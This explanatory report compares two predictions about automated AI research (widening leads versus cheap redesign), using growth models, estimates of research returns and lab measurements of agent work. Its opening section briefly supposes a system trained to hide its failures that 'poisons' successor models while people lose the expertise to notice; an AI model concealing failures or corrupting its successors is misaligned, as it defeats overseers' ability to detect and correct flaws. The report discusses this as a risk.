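# Automated AI Research: Growing Leads or Cheaper Redesign?

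## What are the two predictions, and what does each assume?

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable, such as gathering data, inventing training methods, writing code and running experiments. AI R&D automation means that AI systems do some or all of this work. The idea goes back at least to 1964, when the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion", but the practice is much more recent. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which followed a July 2025 workshop of researchers, forecasters and policy experts, reported that the leading AI companies already use their best models, often before releasing them to the public, to help build better ones. By September 2026, OpenAI believed it had an "automated research intern", a system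 that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction.

People who expect this trend to continue can draw two different conclusions about frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models. The lock-in prediction is that automation will widen the leading lab's lead and fix its design choices in place, because the lab with the best AI researchers will use them to build better ones on top of its existing work. The redesign prediction is that cheap AI labour will make designs easy to replace, so labs will retrain their models, move them to new architectures and drop methods they kept only because replacing them was too much work. Neither prediction has one standard statement. Most parts of the lock-in prediction come from writers on the intelligence explosion, and most parts of the redesign prediction come from programmers who work with coding agents (AI systems that write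 and run code by themselves).

The disagreement matters for catastrophic risk because it bears on whether anyone can still undo an early mistake. Suppose a lab accidentally trains a system to hide its failures, and that system then helps build its successors. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn that misaligned systems, those with goals their makers did not intend, could "poison" later models, and that people who step back from the research may lose the expertise to notice. If designs are hard to abandon, the flaw probably stays, and if the lab is also far ahead, no rival with a sounder design can displace it. If designs change often, the lab gets more chances to remove the flaw but also to introduce a new one.

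### What there is to freeze or change

Building a frontier model involves several layers of choices. The architecture is the arrangement of the neural network. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most state-of-the-art models use the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism helps the network focus on the most relevant parts of its input. In pretraining, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, to produce a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then refines the base model, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. For mathematics and code, the reward can come from an automatic check of the answer. The software stack is the code that spreads the work across thousands of chips and recovers when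 some of them fail. Engineers tune it to both the architecture and the chips, so the choices of architecture, software and chips depend on each other.

Pretraining takes enormous amounts of compute (computing power) and data, while post-training takes a moderate amount of compute and a great deal of human labour, though artificially generated data is reducing the labour needed. Toner and colleagues divide research labour roughly between scientists, who propose hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas deserve compute, and engineers, who write the code, monitor the runs and fix the bugs. Research compute is the computing power a lab uses for experiments and training, as opposed to serving customers. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause in AI development, treats the split as a budget constraint in which customers, capability research and safety research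 draw on the same chips and their shares add up to one.

AI systems that do research blur the division between labour and compute, since they too run on chips. Their labour could be very cheap. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at roughly today's running costs, a single frontier developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. These companies now employ thousands. Labour might therefore become abundant while the compute needed to test ideas stays scarce, and much of the disagreement between the two predictions is about how useful the abundant labour would be then.

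### What counts as a lead

A "lead" can mean a capability gap or a time lag, and the two can move in opposite directions. The capability gap is how much better the leader's systems are than a follower's at the same moment. The time lag is how many months ago the leader's systems were as good as the follower's are now.

In Gan's model, a follower's time lag can shrink while its capability gap grows. The model's capability scale runs from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where AI surpasses human scientists in every field. A leader at full speed takes 18 months to get from 0 to 1 and spends about 15 of them on the first half, because progress accelerates. A follower six months behind at the start trails by only about 0.06 on the scale. A follower three months behind at the finish has only reached the halfway mark, so it trails by 0.5. The time lag has halved, but the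 capability gap has grown more than eightfold. Gan's numbers are illustrative inputs, not measurements, but the same thing can happen wherever progress speeds up, so a claim that a lead has "grown" means little unless it is clear whether the lead is measured in time or capability. A lead compounds when it helps the leader get further ahead, as it would if better models sped up the research behind the next ones.

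### Why old choices persist

Economists use the term path dependence when early choices outlast the reasons for them. By Puffert's definition in *Path Dependence*, an economic outcome is path dependent if it depends on earlier outcomes and present conditions alone cannot explain it. For example, the rails on more than half of the world's railway routes are 4 feet 8½ inches apart because George Stephenson, the British engineer behind the early railways, had worked with that width on coal tramways near Newcastle and kept using it. Engineers have mostly preferred a broader width. Stephenson's own rails and wagons wore out long ago, but his width has lasted because a railway almost never replaces all its track and wheels at once, so each new part has to fit the old ones. Each line also has to connect with its neighbours.

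Whether this is a failure is contested. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued that people who have foresight and can coordinate will fix an inferior outcome unless the fix costs more than it is worth, in which case keeping the old choice is efficient. Puffert replies that people lacked this foresight in the interesting cases. To avoid taking a side, a design choice counts as entrenched here when it stays in use because leaving it is costly, whether or not it is the best choice available. Switching cost is everything a lab spends to leave one design for another, in labour, compute, time and lost know-how. The rule in *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* is that the old technology stays unless the present value of the gain from the new one exceeds the switching cost. Turnover is how often labs replace their designs and methods, or one leading lab displaces another.

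Ports and redesigns require very different amounts of work. A port moves existing software or a model to another framework or chip while keeping its behaviour the same. A redesign replaces a core choice, such as the architecture or training method, so behaviour may change and the lab usually has to retrain the model.

### The premises side by side

Each prediction needs three things to be true.

| The lock-in prediction assumes | The redesign prediction assumes |
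|---|---|
| Better models speed up the research that makes the next models | Labour is the main part of the cost of leaving a design |
| The speed-up stays inside the lab that achieves it | AI systems can supply that labour |
| The lab keeps building on what it already has | Labs use the labour to change designs |

The case that better models speed up research rests on a feedback loop. Chan and colleagues describe AI systems enlarging the effective research workforce, which then produces better AI systems. They also list factors that could slow this loop: ideas get harder to find, compute and data run short, some tasks resist automation, and some processes take time however many researchers are available. Training runs, for example, can last three months or more. Participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe disagreed on whether progress would accelerate or level off. Some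 expected each bottleneck to be overcome in turn, while others expected the tasks that AI cannot do to limit overall progress.

Even if the loop works, it widens a lead only if the leader gains more from it than its followers do, and followers can rent the leader's public models. The prediction of a growing lead therefore depends heavily on the speed-up staying inside the lab. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that automated AI research will take place "almost entirely behind closed doors". Tom Davidson, a researcher at the non-profit Forethought, said in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that keeping the newest models private may become normal once internal AI systems drive most of a lab's progress. But most of the researchers interviewed for that 2025 article thought the labs' best internal models were then only one release ahead of the public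 ones, since a company whose valuation depends on appearing to be ahead can't easily hide its best work.

Secrecy also does not keep results from spreading. Diffusion is the part of a follower's progress that comes from the leader's ideas, products, staff or models. One channel is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distillation can spread advanced capabilities even from models whose weights are private, though it cannot advance the frontier alone. In Gan's illustrative calibration, the follower draws 81% of its initial progress from diffusion. That figure depends on assumptions about lags and catch-up times, so it is weak evidence about real labs, but it shows how much the lock-in prediction depends on the leader keeping the benefits to itself.

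The assumption that a lab keeps building on what it already has gets the least explicit defence. One argument for it starts from an obstacle to fast progress. If long training runs hold back an automated lab, Chan and colleagues suggest, the lab might get around them by repeatedly improving the same model through post-training. It would then speed up while keeping its architecture and pretraining choices. But the same paper counts "novel paradigms in AI" among the advances that automated research could produce, so an argument that research will go faster does not settle which direction it will take.

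The redesign prediction depends on how much of the switching cost is labour. If leaving a design costs 100 units, 80 of them labour, and AI makes labour ten times cheaper, the total falls to 28. If labour is only 20 of the 100, the total falls to 82, and few decisions change. There is some evidence that the larger share is realistic for ordinary software. *Judgment is all you need* is a first-hand account of two big software migrations, one in 2014 and one in 2026, with about three engineers doing most of the work each time. In 2014 they spent the vast majority of their time implementing decisions. In 2026 coding agents did the implementing, and the engineers spent almost all their time designing the approach, reviewing the agents' code and revising the plan when it didn't work in practice. The hard problems of migration remained, and people still had to make the judgements.

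Ports, in which software is rewritten in another language or framework, are the easiest place to see that AI can supply the labour. In May 2026 Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, had just moved from the programming language Zig to Rust. The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, quoted in Willison (2026), wrote that languages "used to be LOCK IN" and that Bun could now probably be moved to any language within a week or two. On the same day Willison (2026) recounted a conversation with someone whose company had used coding agents to rewrite its iPhone and Android apps in React Native, a framework that serves both. That person said the company could just port back if the decision turned out to be wrong. The company had not tested this, but it no longer treated the choice as permanent.

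*The 2nd Phase of Agentic Development* (2026) makes the clearest case that labs would use the labour this way. It argues that building a rival to a large, mature software project such as WordPress, the publishing software, used to be rarely worthwhile, and that now code is cheap, people "can take more shots, more often" at embedded standards. But an AI workforce that can write a replacement can also improve the incumbent, and every improvement makes the incumbent harder to replace. Even a lab with ten thousand AI engineers has to choose between the two, and cheap labour alone doesn't determine which it will choose.

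All of these examples concern programs rather than AI models. Someone porting a program can compare the new version's outputs with the old one's. A new architecture has no such reference, and it needs compute to train. The redesign prediction depends on the inference from "Bun changed languages" to "labs will change architectures."

### Four combinations

The lock-in prediction joins two claims that need not go together, a growing lead and frozen designs. Separating them gives four possible outcomes.

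The lock-in prediction is that a lab's lead grows while its designs stay frozen. In this scenario, a lab trains one very large base model, and its AI researchers spend two years refining it. They find thousands of small tricks, most of which work only for this architecture on these chips. A rival who stole the tricks would need the whole platform to use them. Nobody inside the lab argues for starting over, because a new design would perform worse than the old one for its first few months.

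A lead can also grow while designs change. In this case, the lab's AI researchers are good enough to invent architectures, and the lab replaces its own every few months. Imitation becomes less useful because a rival who copies an older design gets an outdated model. The leader can keep redesigning because it has the most research labour and perhaps the most compute.

Designs might instead freeze while the lead shrinks. Frozen designs can protect a lead, but they can also help followers catch up when labs share the same design. Every lab trains transformers by much the same method, so a technique that works in one lab works in the others. Followers get each gain within months through departing staff, published papers and distillation. Railways were somewhat similar, with many companies using one gauge and hardly any willing to change it alone.

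The last possibility is that the lead shrinks while designs change. The leader has years of code tuned to one manufacturer's chips, and all its tools are built for one architecture. A follower without these commitments uses AI agents to write a new software stack for cheaper chips, trains a different architecture on them, and catches up while the leader is still protecting its investment.

The redesign prediction is about how hard it is to abandon a design and leaves open who will be ahead, so it covers both outcomes in which designs change. Someone can consistently expect the leading lab to pull away and to rebuild its models from scratch every year. The two predictions conflict only on whether designs freeze, which may differ by layer. A lab could port its software stack every quarter, because ports take little work and are easy to check, while keeping the same architecture for five years.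 An outsider counting rewrites would see high turnover even though the choices that shape the model's behavior had not changed.

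## How much AI research do AI systems do now?

Both predictions require AI systems that can do a large part of a lab's research, so it matters how much they already do. Until 2026 outsiders mostly had to guess from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and leave out other parts of research, such as coming up with ideas and choosing between them. It called for companies to track their own research internally, for instance by recording how researchers spend their time. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published some such figures, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has tested public models and examined Anthropic from the inside.

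### OpenAI's two measurements

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) compared how long the company's coding agents ran with how long its research staff worked. Before June, the agents' total was smaller. By mid-August, the agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, or 24.8 hours, as Jungco (2026) calculates in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. This figure includes agents running in parallel and subagents, which are agents started by other agents. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

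Use has grown quickly since. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports an average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day in October. At OpenAI's customer prices, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October, when researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day. Some of that increase could come from researchers switching to more expensive models.

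Running time shows how much work researchers hand over, but an agent that spends eight hours failing to fix a bug adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours fixing it. OpenAI therefore also estimated how often agents succeed. For the September report, it used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes of tasks researchers gave to agents, grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need, and excluded those with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so many of these successes were joint work.

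OpenAI's November follow-up, a second *Research acceleration* report (2026) with the subtitle *The jagged frontier*, has figures for success without any human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports them:

| Tasks that would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

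OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, which could greatly affect the measured success rate. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of debugging tasks and 10% of design tasks. If researchers delegate equal numbers of each, the overall success rate is 35%. If they learn from experience and make debugging 80% of the tasks, the rate rises to 50% although no agent has improved. Changes in delegation could also hide some improvement, since OpenAI's September data showed researchers delegating longer and higher-level work over time. The figures cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so they don't measure what share of all research work agents could do.

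The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25% when they wrote code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. One plausible reason is that a failing training run usually shows clear signs, whereas serving code has to be correct and fast on particular chips.

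### Which parts of the work agents do

To see where agents were working, OpenAI sorted their output using a taxonomy from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. The taxonomy divides AI research into six phases. Suppose a team wonders whether a form of attention that needs less compute would work in its next model. In the *decide* phase, the team picks this idea over others, allocates chips to it, and later continues or drops it. In the *design* phase, it works out the idea and writes the engineering specification. The team then has to *build* the code and datasets, *run* the training and the tests, *analyse* the results, and *communicate* them to the people who choose what goes into the next model.

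In January most of the agents' output was research and infrastructure code, part of the building phase. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and run monitoring. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the agents' output, so they do the least in the deciding phase.

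That last measurement is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI counted tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. A decision to abandon a project may take one sentence, while the project's code may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so planning would be a small share of agents' output even if they made half of the decisions. Staff accounts are better evidence. OpenAI wrote in September that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. In the interviews for the November report, according to The Rundown AI, researchers criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". They credited humans with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to generate key pretraining insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human edge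 in ideas would last.

### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, also from September 2026, looks at the work as a whole instead of the tasks that staff delegate. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI takes no part in a task, to AL5, where AI does it with no human involvement. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises, which Anthropic calls AI "leading" the work. By that standard, its model Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously, but more than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration between people and AI.

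IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured Claude's role in its AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at its most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the level of AI contribution. The index gives more weight to tasks that take more human working time.

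So the system being measured did both the investigating and the grading. The records could also bias the result, since agents log everything they do, while two researchers who agree in conversation to drop an idea may leave no record. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably too large to be due to these problems alone, but the level itself is uncertain. The 26% also isn't directly comparable to OpenAI's 46%, because the 26% is a share of all the work, with people supervising, while the 46% is a success rate on selected tasks without help.

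### What METR's tests add

METR is best known for measuring the time horizons of AI models. A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person four hours, however long the model itself takes. In METR's earlier results, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every four months.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's tests of public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that METR added much longer tasks than before and some open-ended ones. The exponential trend continued on some capabilities, but models did worse on tasks that depend on judgement. METR asked models to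 design new evaluations of AI systems, which is part of METR's own work, and its researchers scored the designs and found none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The split probably comes from how labs train the models. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the gain in mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check. It is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to show, as when a lab chooses a new research direction.

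*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a more direct test of whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to open-ended research. The researchers asked the people who wrote two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions, then gave those questions to frontier agents, along with computing resources and thousands of dollars in AI model credits. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not look up the answers. The paper concludes that agents can't yet do this kind of research. Two papers are a small sample, and agents have improved quickly, so the result is better evidence of a gap between checkable and open-ended tasks than of how long that gap will last.

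Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, and sometimes beat human experts. This is some evidence that AI systems can exercise a kind of research judgement. But the experimenters supplied both ideas and a score to check the predictions against, while a lab choosing its next architecture isn't given two options and can't quickly find out whether it chose well.

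Measurement is getting harder partly because models are reaching the limits of the tests. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems went from about 20% success to near the maximum in fifteen months on a benchmark for reproducing published research results. When METR tested an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, it could only put the horizon at "at least" 16 hours, which was near the limit of what its tasks could measure. Longer tasks would raise that limit, but someone has to work out how long they would take a person, and paying skilled people to spend weeks on each task is expensive. Open-ended tasks also need human judges, as the scoring of the evaluation designs did.

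Human time may also be a misleading measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A straight line on METR's chart does not necessarily mean steady progress. OpenAI's time bands also use human hours as a stand-in for difficulty, so they deserve some of the same caution.

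### Why more agent hours and more code are not more progress

Suppose a research project takes ten days: five writing code, two waiting for training runs, and three choosing what to try and interpreting the results. If agents make the coding ten times faster, the project still takes five and a half days, less than a twofold speedup. Even instant coding would save only another half day. OpenAI says that as automation advances, the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. Computing power is also a bottleneck. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments each in August 2026 than in any month since its records began in January 2025, but the company had also acquired far more computing power, so agents can't account for the whole increase.

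Someone also has to check what agents produce. Suppose a researcher delegates a three-hour task and needs 45 minutes to check the result. If the agent succeeds 25% of the time, the researcher saves 45 minutes on average and spends all of it on checking. At a 46% success rate, the net saving is about 38 minutes. If an automatic test can do the checking, even an agent that usually fails is worth running. Without one, more output can mean a longer queue for review. In October OpenAI released a batch of results from an internal model in mathematics, one of the easier fields in which to check results. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised fourteen others.

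OpenAI asked 101 of its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, which gives a rough idea of the agents' value. The median researcher would have given up 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its headcount. If output is proportional to headcount, a team that does equally well with 60% of its people gets about 1.7 times as much from each of them. That is a big gain, but much smaller than it would be if the agents' 5.7 extra workdays per person were as productive as human workdays. By this estimate, an average agent-workday is worth a little over a tenth of a human one.

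The calculation is crude and relies on hypothetical answers. Nobody had to give up colleagues, and respondents had to imagine working without tools they use every day. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) thought that a survey of staff about their use of AI provided little evidence about risk. It cited the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and its own earlier research, which had found that people give poorly calibrated answers to such questions. Still, the median researcher would give up a larger share of the team's people than of its chips, which fits the view that labour is becoming easier to replace than chips.

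METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best attempt so far to measure progress directly. METR estimated that since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on benchmarks with clearly defined tasks had improved 1.9 times as fast as they had historically (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase, but EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that it had no decisive evidence for this. Nobody ran a controlled experiment, so extra compute or staff could explain some of the change. Faster progress on well-defined tasks also may not extend to vaguer ones.

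Outsiders can't settle the question from the published evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently thinks rivals could use some of its methods. METR added that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

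People also disagree about how much faster labour has to get to double the overall pace of progress. Anthropic had estimated that this would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was then observing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this far too high and guesses that a fivefold speed-up would be enough.

### What each prediction needs from the agents

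Agents now do a great deal of the execution, but people still make most of the choices. This fits the redesign prediction fairly well, since it only needs agents to build what people choose. It fits less well with the result for inference and serving code, which OpenAI's agents can finish alone only 25% of the time. A new architecture usually needs new code of this kind to run efficiently for customers.

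For a lead to compound, agents would also have to help choose what to try. Otherwise, a leader with ten times as many agents would soon be waiting for the same few people to decide what the agents should do next. The Codex contribution to GPT-6.2 Astra is a first sign that agents can help with these choices, and METR's 1.9 suggests that execution alone may already get a leader part of the way to a compounding lead.

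Agents do best on work that can be checked automatically. Changes to an existing model are easy to check, because each one either beats the current score or doesn't. It may take a year to find out whether abandoning the transformer was the right decision. A lab that gives its agents the work they do best will therefore get a lot of refinement of its existing design, unless the people who still set the direction assign them to something else.

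## How could automated research make a lead grow?

If AI systems did all of a lab's research, including choosing what to try next, the quality of its next models would depend on the quality of its current ones. Several writers expect whoever gets there first to stay ahead. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made this argument about countries. Amodei wrote, in a passage quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*, that if China can't get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies will have the most powerful models, at least for a while. Because AI systems can eventually help make smarter ones, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Amodei called this a possibility and said it was unclear how long only these countries would have such models.

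Other versions are stronger. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters think that once AI research is automated, any gap "could only grow over time", so even a small lead becomes insurmountable. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) warns that self-improving AI could widen the capability gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, starts from a "superhuman coder", which the group's scenario places in March 2027, and examines whether better use of existing chips could bring "vast improvement in AI capabilities on the scale of months-years". This forecast is about speed, but if AI improved that fast, a rival a few months behind would have much less capable AI.

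The loop these writers have in mind does widen the capability gap. By itself, though, it doesn't put the rival any more months behind.

### The loop, step by step

Two Forethought reports give the most detailed versions of the loop. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025) examines whether progress would speed up, and *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (August 2025) simulates how far it would go. "Software" here means everything that improves AI apart from more computing power, including architectures, training methods and data. When the quality of software, A, doubles, a lab can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, or it gets an equally useful gain in ability.

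How fast A improves depends on research effort, R, and on how good the software already is:

dA/dt = a × R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here a is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β is above zero because researchers find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more effort.

With human researchers, R grows only as fast as the lab hires. If AI does the research and compute stays fixed, R grows in proportion to A, since better software means more AI researchers. Putting A in place of R gives

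dA/dt = constant × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λ−β), so growth speeds up as the software gets better if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Economists write the ratio λ/β as r, the returns to research, so progress accelerates only if r is above 1. This ratio is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once.

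Forethought illustrates this with imaginary research papers. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers. Two researchers need three months for that, and if the number of papers triples again, the doubling after that takes four and a half months. Progress is slowing, and r is about 0.6. Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, which two researchers write in a month and a half. If the number of papers keeps growing by half, every later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and r is about 1.7. In this model, the software becomes infinitely efficient after eight months. Real software has some limit, so the model must break down before then, but that could happen far above today's level.

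Even a feedback loop that slows over time can produce fast progress for a while. Forethought calculates that if the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, software improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year.

### What r might be

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. The best data come from computer vision, where Epoch AI put r at 1.4. It also estimated 0.8 for computer chess and 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing AI learns from data. None of these estimates covers frontier language models, so Forethought adjusted the vision figure. It doubled 1.4 to 2.8 because a more efficient training method also lets a lab train a more capable model, then raised that to 4 to account for improvements made after pretraining. It cut the figure to 3 because a fixed stock of chips limits experiments, to 1.7 because researchers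 on fixed hardware don't get the easy gains that appear at each new scale, and finally to 1.2 because returns should worsen as software nears its limits. Each step is a judgement, and lowering any one multiplier by a fifth would put r below 1.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to measuring research effort with a single number. If research effort were one quantity, enough first-year students could do better AI research than a star researcher, which is hard to believe. Tadepalli separates efficiency, how much work a chip does on tasks AI can already perform, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can perform at all. Each has its own returns, and an intelligence explosion needs both returns to be above 1. If only efficiency improves, people still have to do the remaining tasks, which slows progress. If only capability improves, the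 lab has to spread the same chips over more tasks.

| Estimate | What it covers | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, March 2025 | Computer vision, from Epoch AI | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Forethought, March 2025 | AI software, hardware fixed | none | 0.5–2 |
| Forethought, August 2025 | AI software, once AI does all the research | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli, October 2026 | Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
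| Tadepalli, October 2026 | Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |

Every range includes 1. In Tadepalli's simulations, an explosion happens in 49% of cases, and the pace of efficiency gains accounts for more of the uncertainty than everything else combined. Published estimates of that pace differ by a factor of ten. The 49% also leaves out some obstacles, because Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute they need for training and experiments.

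In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each improvement in AI currently speeds up research, rather than estimating r from history. They measured capability on an index from Epoch AI, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, and calculated that the loop would sustain itself if one point made research at least 15% more productive. Opus 4.8 scores sixteen points more than the Claude model of February 2025, and Anthropic's engineers have reported becoming four times as productive, which comes to about 9% a point. The authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which puts the loop further below the threshold. But 9% is an average, and they also think the effect has been growing. If the whole gain had come in the last eight points, it would be nearly 20% for each of them.

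Forethought simulated what would happen after a lab replaced each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, giving it 900 times as much research labour. Forethought guesses that software progress would immediately become 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. Holding compute fixed, it estimates about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten. It calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and puts little faith in the exact numbers.

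### The same lag, a wider gap

Suppose two labs follow the same growth law, have the same fixed amount of compute, and learn nothing from each other, but one is three months ahead. In the equation above, the speed of progress depends only on A, so when the follower's software reaches a given level, it improves exactly as fast as the leader's did at that level. The follower therefore stays three months behind, even if growth is explosive.

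Even if the follower stays exactly three months behind, the capability gap can grow, because it equals whatever the leader gained in the last three months. Suppose each doubling of software quality takes 20% less time than the one before. When the latest doubling took eight months, three months is three-eighths of a doubling, so the leader's software is 2^(3/8), or about 1.3, times as good as the follower's. About 28 months later, a doubling takes one month. The two before it took 1.25 and 1.56 months, so the last three months contain about two and a half doublings, and the leader's software is about 5.6 times as good as the follower's.

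Cutting the doubling time by 20% with every doubling is at the fast end of Forethought's range. In its August report, each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r−1)) times as long as the last, where p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when a lab doubles its AI researchers. At the median values, r = 1.2 and p = 0.3, each doubling is only about 3% shorter than the last. A 20% cut requires both to be well above their medians. The value of r has to be about 2.2 if p is 0.6, the top of its range, and higher if p is lower.

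Most of the widening in Forethought's scenario would instead come from the jump in speed when AI takes over the research. The report assumes that software quality has recently doubled about every three months, so a leader three months ahead has software twice as good. If progress becomes eight times faster, software quality doubles about every 11 days. By the time the follower automates its own research three months later, the leader's software has doubled eight times and is 256 times as good as the follower's. With a twofold speed-up, the lowest in the range, it would be four times as good. This widening requires only a one-off speed-up, so it doesn't depend on r being above 1.

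If r is below 1, the gap later shrinks again. In Forethought's example with r at 0.7, the first doubling takes a month and each one after it takes about 35% longer. A three-month lag is a gap of about 5x after three months, but less than 2x after ten. The gap eventually shrinks even if r starts well above 1, because the leader slows down as it nears the limits of what software can do, and the follower gets there three months later. So a lead that comes only from acceleration is temporary. Supporters of the dominance doctrine reply that the leader would use its time ahead to gain military and economic control, but the growth equation doesn't model what the leader does with its lead.

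### What would lengthen the lag

The follower falls further behind in time only if it improves more slowly from a given level than the leader did. The most obvious reason would be that it has less compute. Suppose the leader has twice as many chips as its rival, so it can run twice as many AI researchers and experiments. With Forethought's median value for the parameter that accounts for duplicated work, λ = 0.6, doubling research effort makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. Progress that takes the leader 12 months then takes the follower about 18, so a three-month lag grows to about nine.

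The leader can pay for those chips with the money its better models earn. Cunningham and colleagues call this an economic feedback loop and think it is already at work inside individual AI companies. The loop may be weaker than it sounds, since investors rather than customers cover most of the labs' spending, though investors also like to back the leader. But if both labs' compute grows at the same rate over the year, the follower reaches each level with more chips than the leader had there, gets through it faster, and closes some of the lag.

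Chips may also determine which improvements a lab can use. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Gundlach and others suggesting that algorithmic progress has mostly helped very large training runs. As an extreme case, they set capability equal to min(A, T) × T, where A is the level of the algorithms and T is training compute. If A is 5, a lab with 10 units of compute gets 50 and a lab with 5 units gets 25. If A rises to 10 for both labs, the gap grows, because the bigger lab gets 100 while the smaller one still gets 25, having too little compute to use the better algorithms.

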